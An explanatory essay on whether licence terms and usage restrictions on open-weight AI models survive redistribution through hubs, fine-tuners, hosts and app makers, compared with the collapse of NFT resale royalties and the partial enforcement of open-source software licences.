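# Can usage restrictions travel with openly released model weights?

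## How open weights reach their users, and what a restriction would have to survive

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, for anyone to download and run. Developers often attach a usage restriction to the release, which is a term that forbids or conditions what a recipient may do with the model. A restriction might ban harassment, for example, or require companies above a certain size to ask permission first. Most people who use the model never deal with the developer. They get it through websites that store models, programmers who modify them, companies that rent out access and firms that build products on top. Any of these intermediaries can keep the developer's terms, replace them or lose them, so a restriction may have little effect by the time the model reaches its users.

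### What a downloaded model is

A model's weights are just arrays of floating-point numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer (Henderson and Lemley, 2025, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). A computer needs separate inference software to run the model, and anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software easily. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of running models on one's own machine, lists the other parts: a registry where people find the model, metadata that tells the software how to interpret the weights, a loadable file format, and scripts that convert between formats.

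All of these parts work without the developer's permission. The licence is a text file stored with the weights, or a label on their download page. Deleting the file doesn't change how the model runs.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to the developer's machines through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Henderson and Lemley describe how a political action committee backing Dean Phillips for US president used an OpenAI model to build a "clone" of the candidate that talked to voters. OpenAI banned the chatbot developer's account, citing its usage policies. If the committee had downloaded open weights instead, there would have been no account to ban. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the maker of an open-weight model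 can only watch for misuse and then take legal action.

NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, pointed out in a 2024 report that developers who release weights give up the ability to monitor what users do as well as to control it. They also cannot take the copies back. A website can delist a model, and Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think this is a real barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted its Llama model, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

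NTIA expects large or heavily used models to run in commercial data centres more often than small ones. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few people own a computer that could run a model this large. Users of the largest open models will therefore mostly reach them through a company that runs them, and that company can see their requests, which the developer cannot.

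### The terms a developer can attach

Restrictions come in three kinds, and each kind falls on a different person.

A behavioural restriction forbids a type of act, whoever commits it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, reviewed the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Twenty-six of the policies explicitly ban harassment or abuse, but only seven ban weapons-related content. The forbidden act usually happens in private, at the end of the distribution chain, and no one can detect it without reading the model's output.

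A commercial restriction limits who may profit from the model, or how. Some developers forbid commercial use altogether. Others set a threshold, as Alibaba Cloud did when it restricted firms with more than 100 million users from using its Qwen-VL model. A ban on training rival models with the model's outputs is also a commercial restriction. To enforce such a term, a developer looks for a company that broke it. Companies are easier to find than individual messages, and they have money to lose.

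A notice duty obliges the recipient to tell people something, typically the model's name. For Kimi K2, an earlier model, Moonshot added one paragraph to the standard MIT licence. The paragraph, which Willison quotes, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2" on its interface. This combines a notice duty with a commercial threshold. Such mixtures are common, so the three kinds describe individual terms better than whole licences. Anyone who opens the product can check for the name, but only someone who already suspects that the product uses Kimi would think to look.

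The licence that carries such terms may be one of several types. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows any use and requires little more than keeping the notices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site Hugging Face. A copyleft licence adds the condition that anyone who distributes a modified version must put it under the same licence. This condition keeps the work open without limiting how people use it. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License also forbid extra restrictions on later versions, so a developer cannot simply add a weapons ban to one.

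A behavioural-use licence allows free copying and modification but forbids listed uses. The Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are the best-known family, and the research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under one of them. These licences fall outside the standard definition of open source, which does not let a licence exclude fields of activity.

Developers also write acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses and may be part of the licence or separate from it. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues found no reference to the policy in either the licence terms or the model cards, the documentation pages that accompany the models. A person who downloads one of these Apache-licensed models in good faith therefore sees a licence that permits any use. It also remains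 unsettled how any of these instruments apply to weights, which, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) stresses, are learned parameters and not source code.

### One model, five hand-overs

Larch is an invented language model. Its developer publishes it with one restriction of each kind: nobody may use Larch to harass people, companies that earn more than $20 million a month must buy a separate licence, and every product must show the words "Built with Larch". A pass-through clause requires anyone who redistributes Larch to impose the same terms on the next recipient.

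The developer first uploads Larch to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people upload and download models. The developer has the most control just before the upload, when it writes the terms and can require downloaders to accept them before they get the files. After the upload, its control depends on other people.

A programmer who wants a version of Larch for customer service downloads it from the hub. The hub decides how prominently to show the licence, whether visitors must agree to it before they can download the files, and whether to remove uploads that break it. Klyman reports that hubs have struggled to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models, each of which may have its own restrictions. A hub can track downloads, but once the files are on the programmer's machine, it knows no more than the developer does about how they are used.

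The programmer fine-tunes Larch, training it further on support transcripts, and uploads the result as a new model, Larch-Support. The programmer also chooses the licence label on its page. The pass-through clause requires the developer's terms, but the programmer may pick MIT out of habit. Henderson and Lemley observe that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences even where they should not. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models on Hugging Face and found a different licence on the derivative in 14.98%. Some of those changes will be legitimate, since certain licences allow relabelling. But Google's Gemma licence requires people to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, and Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. The same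 choice can recur with each new derivative, and one IBM model in the study, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives across five generations.

A hosting company now picks up Larch-Support, runs it on its own machines and sells access. The host can see what users ask for, which nobody could while the files sat on private computers. It could filter out harassment or cut off a customer. However, its customers sign the host's terms. For instance, the chip maker NVIDIA offers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a trial service. NVIDIA's page *moonshotai kimi k2 5* puts the service under NVIDIA's terms and the use of the model under NVIDIA's model licence, then lists Moonshot's modified MIT licence as "Additional Information". Klyman notes that hosts' policies do not line up neatly with developers' policies, and that a host with many models would have to build separate ways to enforce each model's restrictions. In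 2024 Klyman saw little evidence that hosts had done so.

An application maker buys access from the host and builds a chat assistant for online shops. It controls the assistant's interface, so it alone decides whether "Built with Larch" appears there. It knows its own revenue and can ban abusive users. But if the programmer relabelled the model and the host copied the label, the firm may not know that Larch ever had a restrictive licence.

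The fifth hand-over is to the shopper who types into the assistant. The shopper has accepted at most the shop's terms of service and has probably never heard of Larch, although the developer wrote the harassment ban with such people in mind. A more technical user could also download Larch directly from the hub and run it at home, with no host or application maker to apply any restriction.

Real chains do not always follow this order. In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Users spotted references to it, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Here one company was both the fine-tuner and the application maker, and the host came before the fine-tuning. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said Cursor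 used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement of that sort can replace the public licence, so the missing name does not by itself show a breach. Users could identify the underlying model from stray references, but they could not read the terms that governed it, so they could not tell whether Cursor had complied.

### Three tests

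Each time the weights change hands, a restriction faces three separate tests. The test of text is whether the sender passes the restriction's wording on. The test of binding force is whether the terms bind the recipient, so that somebody could enforce them. The test of conduct is whether the terms change what the recipient does. The rest of the analysis uses these names.

Text is the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare hundreds of thousands of labels. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written for machine learning, the sort that prohibit uses such as surveillance, survive only 4.2% of the transitions from a model to an application. This figure covers only labels, and an application maker may put one licence on its own code while the model inside remains subject to another.

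The law determines whether a restriction binds someone who receives the weights. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, a rule called privity. A copyright holder can also enforce its rights against people who never agreed to a contract, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights at all. Neither a label nor a contract shows how people actually use the weights.

Larch can pass the test of text and fail both of the others. Suppose the programmer copies the full licence into Larch-Support, the host links to it from its catalogue, and the application maker reads it. The text has arrived intact. But the application maker's only contract is with the host, which never included the harassment ban in that contract, so unless copyright gives the developer a claim, the application maker owes the developer nothing. The application maker installs no filter, and a user generates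 abuse.

Henderson and Lemley say that openly available image generators almost universally carry terms that would prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent. People have used the generators to make such images anyway, and as of 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over it. They do point to a lawsuit by the San Francisco City Attorney against the operators of websites that misused open models.

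Users may also behave as Larch's developer wished even when the licence text is gone and the developer binds nobody. For example, a host that has never seen the Larch licence may ban harassment under its own policy. The developer's restriction did not cause that behaviour, so it does not pass the test of conduct, which requires a restriction to make a recipient act differently from how it would have acted without the restriction.

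Terms of doubtful legal force might still change what users do. Klyman expects companies to comply with the policies on open-weight models because their lawyers dislike risk, but doubts that the average individual will change much. That is plausible, but licence files cannot confirm it, because they look the same whether a company gave up a forbidden use or never wanted it.

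## A precedent that failed: NFT royalties that marketplaces stopped collecting

A non-fungible token (NFT) is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It identifies one digital item, usually an artwork or a collectible picture, and the account that owns it. Many creators asked for a resale royalty, a percentage of the price each time the NFT was sold again. Like the terms on model weights, this request accompanied a digital item through businesses that the creator did not control. NFT sales leave a public record, so researchers can check whether people paid the royalty, which they could not learn from a licence file. Between 2022 and 2024, the large marketplaces that had collected the royalty made it optional, and the average rate paid fell below 1%.

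### How the royalty worked

Tunç, Cavusoglu and Zheng (2024), in *Resale Royalty in Non-Fungible Token Marketplaces*, trace resale royalties to France in the 1920s, where a law gave artists 3% of the price when their work sold publicly for more than 100 francs. NFT royalties had no comparable law behind them. A marketplace could write the royalty into its software, but nobody was legally obliged to pay it, according to Blockworks' *How NFT Royalties Work*.

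On OpenSea, then the largest marketplace, a creator entered a royalty rate, generally between 2.5% and 10%, and an account to receive the money. OpenSea deducted the royalty and its own 2.5% fee from the seller's proceeds, and paid the royalty to the creator every couple of weeks.

Some creators earned a lot from royalties, but most earned very little. *NFT Royalties*, a 2022 study by the crypto finance company Galaxy, reports that Yuga Labs made $2.2 million when it first sold its Bored Ape Yacht Club pictures in 2021, then another $54 million from a 2.5% royalty on resales. Other creators copied the model and raised the rate, first to 5% and sometimes to 7.5% or more. Galaxy counted more than $1.8 billion in royalties on Ethereum, the main blockchain for NFTs, 80% of which went to 482 collections. In *Economics of NFTs*, Falk, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that the median collection in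 their data had earned 0.036 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $100 at the April 2022 price.

### Why the token could not collect it

Most Ethereum NFTs follow a standard called ERC-721. Each collection has a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) that records which account owns each token. To sell an NFT, the owner first authorises a marketplace's contract to move it. When a buyer pays, the marketplace's contract divides the money and calls the collection's contract to transfer the token to the buyer's account.

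The transfer instruction doesn't include a price. *SACRÉ BLEU* (Huber and Schlosberg, 2024) points out that an ERC-721 contract processes a sale, a gift and a move between two accounts of the same person in the same way. The contract therefore can't calculate a percentage royalty or even detect a sale. A creator could charge for every transfer, but then collectors would pay just to move NFTs between their own accounts. Galaxy adds that traders could avoid even this charge by locking the NFT inside another contract and trading the claim to it.

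A later standard, EIP-2981 (also called ERC-2981), lets a collection's contract report what royalty the creator wants. A marketplace can look up the royalty and choose whether to pay it. EIP-2981 states that payment "must be voluntary", because a transfer is not always a sale.

For a while, even the request for a royalty could get lost between marketplaces. OpenSea recognised royalties only for whole collections, so if an artist set a royalty on a single piece at the marketplace Rarible and the buyer resold it on OpenSea, the artist got nothing, according to Blockworks. The software company Manifold addressed this by building a shared registry on the blockchain, where any marketplace could look up a creator's rate. A marketplace could still ignore the rate, because the registry did not make it binding.

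Huber and Schlosberg say that many creators believed the software enforced royalty payments, when payment depended on goodwill and on traders not knowing of alternatives. Some creators have since begun to doubt that they will be paid. *Intellectual Property Rights and Entrepreneurship in the NFT Ecosystem* (2025) surveyed 100 creators and found that 84% used smart-contract royalties, while 59% were unsure whether they would be paid across platforms.

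Some traders were bypassing the marketplaces before any of them dropped royalties. *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (2021) searched the blockchain for NFTs that were listed on OpenSea but apparently sold privately. It counted 56,920 cases in which one account sent an NFT to another and received a payment from it within 15 minutes. The real number may be higher, because the method misses payments made off the blockchain. In a private sale, whoever goes first has to trust the other party to follow through, and a marketplace without royalties removes that risk.

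### From sudoswap to OpenSea's surrender

Sudoswap, a marketplace that opened on 9 July 2022, collected no royalties and charged a fee of only 0.5%. Its users traded with pools of NFTs and currency at prices set by a formula, which suited the cheaper, interchangeable items in a collection. Gem, a comparison site that OpenSea had bought that April, soon listed sudoswap's offers alongside those from other marketplaces. On 26 August a larger marketplace, X2Y2, let buyers decide whether to pay royalties. The Defiant's *Artists Say NFT Markets Betray Web3 by Nixing Royalty Payments* attributes that decision partly to sudoswap's listing on Gem.

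The same contest moved faster on another blockchain, Solana, where the marketplace Magic Eden handled about 90% of trading. On 13 September, Magic Eden announced MetaShield, a tool that let creators flag or blur the image of an NFT whose seller had avoided the royalty. Galaxy reports that Magic Eden's share then fell to as low as 60% within a few weeks as traders moved to royalty-free rivals. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), Magic Eden made royalties optional on 15 October. Its share then returned to about 90%.

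This is good evidence that royalties were driving Solana traders away, though not proof, because it covers only a few weeks in a volatile market. OpenSea lost much less business to royalty-free marketplaces in the same period and still had about 80% of NFT trading in autumn 2022. Galaxy suggests that Solana attracted more people who bought NFTs to resell quickly, while Ethereum had more wealthy collectors who intended to keep them.

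In October 2022, Blur opened on Ethereum and targeted frequent traders. It eventually required a royalty of only 0.5%. If a trader sells an NFT for 10 ETH on a marketplace that collects a 5% royalty and a 2.5% fee, the creator gets 0.5 ETH, the marketplace gets 0.25 ETH and the seller keeps 9.25 ETH. With a 0.5% royalty and no marketplace fee, the creator gets 0.05 ETH and the seller keeps 9.95 ETH.

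The seller gains 0.7 ETH by switching, of which 0.45 comes out of the creator's royalty. If the trader had bought the NFT for 9.3 ETH, the first sale would lose 0.05 ETH and the second would make 0.65. A collector who sells once in five years may not care much, but for someone who trades daily on such margins, the royalty can determine whether trading is worthwhile. The marketplace earned nothing from the royalty and could lose its fee if the seller left. The Blockworks opinion piece *Greed killed NFT royalties. The marketplaces that dropped them could be next* notes that most marketplaces that gave up royalties kept their own fees.

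In November 2022, OpenSea tried to preserve royalties by launching the Operator Filter, code that creators could add to a collection's contract. The code blocked any transfer handled by a contract on a list of marketplace contracts that did not enforce royalties. The artist Tyler Hobbs had already used a similar blocklist for a project called QQL.

The filter identified marketplaces by the address of the contract they used, and OpenSea (2023) later described how marketplaces could get around it. Those that ignored royalties could process their sales through Seaport, the same contract that marketplaces enforcing royalties used, so blocking Seaport would have blocked both. OpenSea named Blur, LooksRare and a smaller marketplace, Dew, among those that got around the filter.

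In February 2023 OpenSea cut royalties after what The Block (2023) calls tension with Blur, but it kept the filter for the time being. CoinDesk (2023) reported that by that summer OpenSea enforced a creator's full rate only if the collection's contract contained an enforcement method. Otherwise the minimum was 0.5%, the same as Blur's. Traders on both sites could choose to pay more, but few seem to have done so.

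OpenSea announced that it would switch off the filter on 31 August 2023 and make royalties optional for new collections. It would keep enforcing royalties through 29 February 2024 for collections that already used the filter and for existing collections on blockchains other than Ethereum, and then make those optional too. OpenSea argued that the filter had needed every marketplace to cooperate, and that most trading was already moving to sites with no royalty.

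Market figures support what OpenSea said about competition, though it had an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. Blur had more than 70% of daily NFT trading on Ethereum by then, according to *NFT exchanges knocked for slashing artist royalty rates amid painful slump* (Shukla, 2023). *For artists to earn better compensation from NFTs* (Barrett, 2023) reports that Yuga Labs responded to OpenSea's announcement by keeping its new NFTs off the site. Few creators had collections popular enough for such a boycott to matter.

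### How much of the loss came from the marketplaces

Shukla, using data from the research firm Nansen, reports that royalties fell 98%, from $269 million in January 2022 to $4.3 million in July 2023. The rate paid per sale fell from as much as 5% to 0.6%. The NFT market was collapsing at the same time, so optional royalties don't account for all of creators' lost income. Trading volume had dropped 95% from $17 billion in January 2022, according to Token Terminal, another data firm.

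If royalties had fallen only in line with trading, creators would have received about $13 million in July 2023. They received about $9 million less. Falling demand accounts for most of the total drop in royalties, but the lower royalty rate also cut what creators would otherwise have received that month by about two thirds.

That estimate may understate how much creators lost. Royalties of $4.3 million at 0.6% imply sales of about $720 million, on which a 5% royalty would have yielded $36 million. The two estimates differ because $269 million is only 1.6% of $17 billion, so either the typical rate in January 2022 was well under 5% or the two firms counted different trades. Both estimates also assume that people would have traded just as much with the higher royalty, which is doubtful. Even so, creators seem to have received between an eighth and a third of what the July trade would have brought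 them at earlier rates.

The fall in the price of ether explains only part of the slump, because creators also earned less ether. CoinDesk reports that they earned 28,000 ETH in the best week of April 2022 and 2,000 ETH in the best week of June 2023, a fall of 93%. Weak demand probably also helped to lower royalty rates. Galaxy thinks that the slump made traders more sensitive to price and more resentful of creators who kept collecting money without delivering what they had promised.

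Falk and colleagues examined the transactions themselves, on three marketplaces. Their data do not cover Blur.

| Marketplace | Period | Sales | Sales recorded as including a royalty | Mean rate | Median rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSea, older contract (Wyvern) | Feb–Aug 2022 | 7.9 million | 94.6% | 7.90% for both OpenSea contracts | 8.33% for both OpenSea contracts |
| OpenSea, newer contract (Seaport) | June 2022–Mar 2024 | 13.7 million | 83.9% | as above | as above |
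| LooksRare | Dec 2021–Apr 2023 | 0.4 million | 64.9% | 6.40% | 5.38% |
| X2Y2 | Feb 2022–Mar 2024 | 1.9 million | 100% | 0.67% | 0.00% |

Falk and colleagues describe all the sales in the X2Y2 row as having "enforced royalties", but the median rate is zero, so the count must include sales with a royalty of zero. The rate is the better guide here, and X2Y2's is less than a tenth of OpenSea's.

OpenSea's high average is consistent with Nansen's 0.6%. Falk and colleagues combine months of full enforcement with months of optional payment, and they seem to average over collections, so an obscure collection counts as much as Bored Ape Yacht Club. The share of OpenSea sales that paid any royalty fell between the older contract and the newer one. This figure probably understates the decline in royalties, because a sale that paid the 0.5% minimum counts the same as one that paid 8%.

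The artist Matt Kane told Shukla that some collectors chose to send royalties manually after trading on a site that did not collect them, though others felt no obligation to.

### The case against the royalty

Many traders never accepted that creators deserved a share of later sales. OpenSea defended its change of policy by saying that buyers expect to own an NFT outright, as they would a physical object, and to sell it wherever they like. Galaxy describes the NFT Worlds project, whose team had earned $15 million from a 9.5% royalty even though its virtual land was trading 94% below its peak. The team collected the royalty even when owners sold at a loss.

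Buyers also could not always rely on the royalty rate they saw, because the creator could raise it before they resold the item. The 2021 security study found 157,450 instances in which the royalty on an OpenSea item was higher than at its previous sale, across 8.8% of collections.

Economists have a different objection, that buyers take the royalty into account from the start. Suppose a buyer expects to resell an NFT for 10 ETH and cares only about the average outcome. Without a royalty, the buyer will pay the creator up to 10 ETH. With a 5% royalty, the buyer will keep only 9.5 ETH from the resale and so will pay no more than 9.5 at first. The creator then gets 9.5 ETH now and 0.5 later, for the same total of 10.

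Falk and colleagues prove that the royalty makes no difference in this idealised market, then show how it can help creators in more realistic ones. A reseller who carries all the risk of an uncertain price demands a discount, and a royalty moves some of that risk and some of the possible gain to the creator. A royalty also gives the creator a share of the profit when resellers understand demand better than the creator does. Finally, it can let a creator who has to sell a whole collection at one price benefit when resellers charge different buyers different prices. This last effect may be small. In their example with two tokens, it adds about 2.9% to the creator's revenue.

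The evidence from actual sales is less favourable to royalties. Tunç and colleagues studied NFTs on Rarible, where creators could choose their own rates. To separate the effect of the royalty from other differences between creators, they used a change in October 2021 that let creators list NFTs without first paying to record them on the blockchain. Creators who avoided that cost set lower royalties. UBC Sauder's *Resale royalties may be a money loser for artists selling NFTs* (2025), a summary from one of the researchers' universities, reports that each 1% increase in the royalty rate was associated with a 4% fall in the sale price, in data covering more than 4.7 million NFTs. Resales did not make up the difference within four years. NFTs with higher royalties were also less likely to sell and took longer when they did.

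Falk and colleagues reply that this study includes only creators who chose to list their work, so it misses people who would have stayed out of the market without a royalty. That is a fair point, but the creators who did list still earned less. Falk and colleagues' own model also allows for cases in which royalties put off so many buyers that the best rate is zero. Tunç and colleagues would keep royalties but suggest a cap, a sliding scale or a charge on profits alone.

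Neither study settles whether it was fair to stop collecting royalties on NFTs that creators had already sold. In the 10 ETH example, the creator accepted 9.5 because they expected another 0.5 in royalties later. If the marketplace then drops the royalty, the buyer keeps both the discount and the 0.5. So the argument about full ownership is stronger for new collections than for old ones.

### Putting enforcement into the token

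After marketplaces stopped collecting royalties, creators who still wanted them had to design the token to block any sale that didn't pay the royalty. Anatoly Yakovenko, who created Solana, thought this would require a different idea of ownership. In the scheme Galaxy attributes to him, the user would share ownership with the creator's contract, which could take the NFT away if the user broke the royalty rules.

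The design that large marketplaces adopted, ERC-721C, is less drastic. It comes from the company Limit Break and adds a check to every transfer. OpenSea's *Creator Fee Enforcement*, a guide for programmers, explains how this works with Seaport:

1. The creator links the collection to a separate contract called a transfer validator.
2. When somebody buys an NFT through a participating marketplace, OpenSea's software confirms that the order includes the royalty and sets a temporary approval in the validator.
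3. During the transfer, the collection's contract asks the validator whether the approval is there. If not, the transfer fails and the NFT stays with the seller.
4. The software removes the approval after the transfer, so nobody can reuse it for an unpaid sale.

The token still cannot determine the price, so it relies on approved software to do so and blocks transfers that lack the approval. The Operator Filter failed because using Seaport was enough for a sale to go through. Now the order itself must include the royalty.

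OpenSea began supporting ERC-721C in April 2024. OpenSea's *Creator earnings* (2024) says that a collection enforcing royalties this way can be sold only on OpenSea and on marketplaces that use Limit Break's payment system, which then included Magic Eden, unless the creator approves others. Buyers therefore have fewer places to resell the NFT. OpenSea also planned "earnings matching" to protect its users if a creator's royalty was lower on another marketplace, so it still faced pressure to match the lowest royalty.

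ERC-721C can restrict more than sales. MetaLamp, a software developer, notes that creators can use the standard to block direct transfers between people. Manifold, whose registry had helped marketplaces find royalty rates, declined to support ERC-721C directly. In *ERC721-C Support*, the company objected that the standard stops smart-contract wallets from holding NFTs. These wallets are accounts controlled by a program, such as one that requires several people to approve a payment. An owner might want one for security, with no intention of avoiding royalties.

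Huber and Schlosberg propose ERC-7526, a way to enforce royalties without a list of approved marketplaces. After each transfer, the new owner can declare what the NFT is worth and pay a royalty on that amount. If the new owner doesn't pay, the previous owner may take the NFT back for free and keep the buyer's money. Someone moving an NFT between their own accounts can safely skip the payment, because nobody else has the right to take it back. To discourage buyers from declaring too little, the contract lets anyone buy the NFT at the declared price for a limited time.

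A buyer could still bribe the previous owners not to take the NFT back, but would need them to lock up money as a guarantee. Huber and Schlosberg calculate that, with a 3.5% royalty and a 3.5% interest rate, this would be worthwhile only for an agreement with one previous owner for up to a year, or with twelve for up to a month. The proof assumes that people act rationally, but real owners make mistakes. A buyer could lose the NFT by forgetting to pay, or might have to sell it after paying but guessing its value too low.

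Some creators instead looked for marketplaces that would enforce royalties. Yuga Labs set up a marketplace for its collections with Magic Eden, and Limit Break's Gabriel Leydon said the marketplace used ERC-721C. SuperRare and Art Blocks, which specialise in art, were still enforcing royalties in August 2023, when the big general marketplaces were not. Such alliances work best for creators whose NFTs are in enough demand that buyers will go to a particular site for them.

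By 2026 enforcement had become possible again for some NFTs. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Falk and colleagues write that ERC-721C and a comparable system on Solana, Metaplex's Programmable NFT, have made "meaningful progress". They don't report how many collections use these systems or how much the systems collect in royalties, and their transaction data end in March 2024, just before OpenSea adopted ERC-721C. According to Huber and Schlosberg, most existing NFT contracts cannot be changed, so their creators cannot switch to these systems and still depend on the marketplace or the seller's generosity for any royalty.

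## A precedent that partly held: open-source software licences

Open-source licences rest on copyright law, whereas NFT royalties had no law behind them. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals court held that breaking an open-source licence's conditions can be copyright infringement. Programmers, device makers and app developers have passed code along under such licences for decades. Many keep the required notices, and some companies publish code when a licence requires it, usually after a complaint. Limits on how people may use the software have fared worse. Careful distributors tended to drop or replace software that carried them.

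### What copyleft requires of a distributor

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which a machine can run. Companies usually ship only the binary. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which covers the Linux operating-system kernel, requires a company that distributes a program to include the licence and keep the copyright notices. The company must also supply the matching source code, either with the product or through a written offer valid for three years. The source includes the scripts that control how the program is compiled and installed. The company must release any changes it has made to the program under the same licence.

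These duties begin when someone distributes the program. A company that runs a modified GPL program only on its own machines does not have to share the code. The Affero version of the licence, the AGPL, extends the duty to modified programs that people use over a network.

The buyer of a television can often spot a breach without the manufacturer's help. The buyer first looks for the licence and the source-code offer in the manual and the menus. If they are missing, a programmer can extract the software from the television and search it, because compiling leaves many error messages and function names intact. For example, Duan, Bijlani and colleagues, in *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*, recognised the image library LibPNG by function names that begin with "png_". The buyer can then request the source code and try to compile it, which will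 probably fail if files are missing.

### How often distributors comply

In that 2017 study, Duan and colleagues searched 1.6 million free Android apps for open-source code. Their tool, OSSPolice, compared text, function names and other features of each app with about 8,000 popular open-source projects. They first tested it on apps whose contents they knew. For components written in C or C++, 82% of its matches were correct, and it found 87% of the components present. They then set stricter thresholds for licence findings, because an accusation of infringement is serious.

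About 40,000 apps contained C or C++ code under the GPL or AGPL, and about 2,000 contained Java code under those licences. The tool found clear signs of published source code for only 55 apps.

These results may overstate non-compliance, which looks almost universal, because 34,055 of the apps contained the same library, the PDF viewer MuPDF. Its owner also sells commercial licences that let customers keep their code private, and customers of one licensee, Adobe, may do the same. MuPDF's developers sent back a list of app makers who used the library without being customers, so some of the breaches were apparently real, though Duan and colleagues don't say how many. An app maker could also have published its code somewhere the tool didn't look, or been willing to supply it on request.

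To test that last possibility, the researchers asked ten app developers for their source code. None provided it. One had advertised its app as GPL software but sent only a link to another app it described as "99%" similar. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the search had not simply missed the source code.

Duan and colleagues think developers used MuPDF and a similar library, iText, because they could find no free alternative with easier terms. Not every owner of the code could enforce its licence. The video project FFmpeg told the researchers it lacked the resources to do so. In the mailing-list thread *FFMpeg GPL license Violations by Android apps* (2017), one of its developers, Carl Eugen Hoyos, invited them to send their list but warned, "There's really not much we can do".

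Licence problems also occur in the code of larger companies, which have more to lose. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) found licence conflicts in 68% of 947 commercial codebases that the company audited between November 2024 and October 2025, up from 56% a year earlier. The figure was 59% excluding conflicts between two outside components.

Black Duck sells these audits, so it benefits when the results alarm people. Its customers often order an audit because of an acquisition or a regulatory requirement, so they are not a random sample of companies. A conflict means that two licences have incompatible terms, or that a component's licence does not fit the way the company plans to distribute its product. This is not necessarily a breach, because the company can still remove the component before it ships the product. The codebase with the most conflicts had 2,675,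 although 77% of its components were under the permissive Apache licence.

The increase is still believable, because the average number of open-source components in an application rose from 911 to 1,180 in a year. In a typical codebase, 64% of components are included automatically because another component depends on them, and developers are unlikely to have read the licences of components they never chose.

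Programmers also copy files directly from one project to another, which leaves no entry in the list of components. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) traced such copying across World of Code, an archive that covers most public open-source software, and found potential non-compliance in 39.4% of the pairs of original and copying projects. Tools that read declared components would have detected only 2.43% of the reuse.

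Much of this risk comes from projects with an unclear licence or none. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) reports that 83% of the projects in its dataset had no formal licence. Someone who copies from such a project may be infringing copyright, but is not ignoring a condition the author wrote down. The 39.4% is therefore weak evidence of how people treat conditions they have seen.

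*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found both the full licence text and a copyright notice in 74.2% of 16,408 permissively licensed applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 3.2% of permissively labelled models on Hugging Face. This measures whether developers document their own licences, which is easier than preserving everyone else's. All the applications used AI models, so they may not represent software in general. Earlier research cited in the paper found incomplete licence information in 7.3% of packages on NPM, the main JavaScript registry, and 14.91% on Maven, its Java counterpart.

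### Who enforces the conditions

Few copyright holders go to court over a free program. In the United States, a nonprofit called the Software Freedom Conservancy has brought or supported several of the main cases. Some concerned BusyBox, a set of small utilities used in many routers and televisions. Companies had shipped it without the source code or the licence text, and Jahanshahi and colleagues note that they often agreed to release the code to end the lawsuits. In 2010 a federal judge awarded $90,000 in damages against the television maker Westinghouse Digital Electronics, which had stopped defending itself.

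In Germany, individual programmers were the first to enforce open-source licences. In 2004 Harald Welte, who had helped write Linux's firewall, won an injunction in Munich against the router seller Sitecom. It was one of the first court decisions anywhere to enforce the GPL. Two years later, Welte's project, gpl-violations.org, reported its hundredth resolved case.

Another firewall developer, Patrick McHardy, turned the same kind of claim into a source of income. McHardy got companies to sign a promise to comply or pay a penalty, then claimed the penalty when they breached the licence again. The other leaders of the firewall project suspended McHardy in 2016. The next year, many Linux developers publicly committed to let first-time offenders keep their rights if they fixed a breach within 30 days of being notified. They evidently worried that aggressive enforcement would scare companies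 away from Linux.

The Linux developer Christoph Hellwig had less success against the software company VMware. A Hamburg court dismissed the case in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown which of his protected code was in VMware's product, and an appeal failed in 2019. VMware nevertheless said it would remove the disputed code. In a later German case, which the Conservancy also funded, a customer named Sebastian Steck sued the router maker AVM for missing source material. AVM handed it over before the court ruled on the merits.

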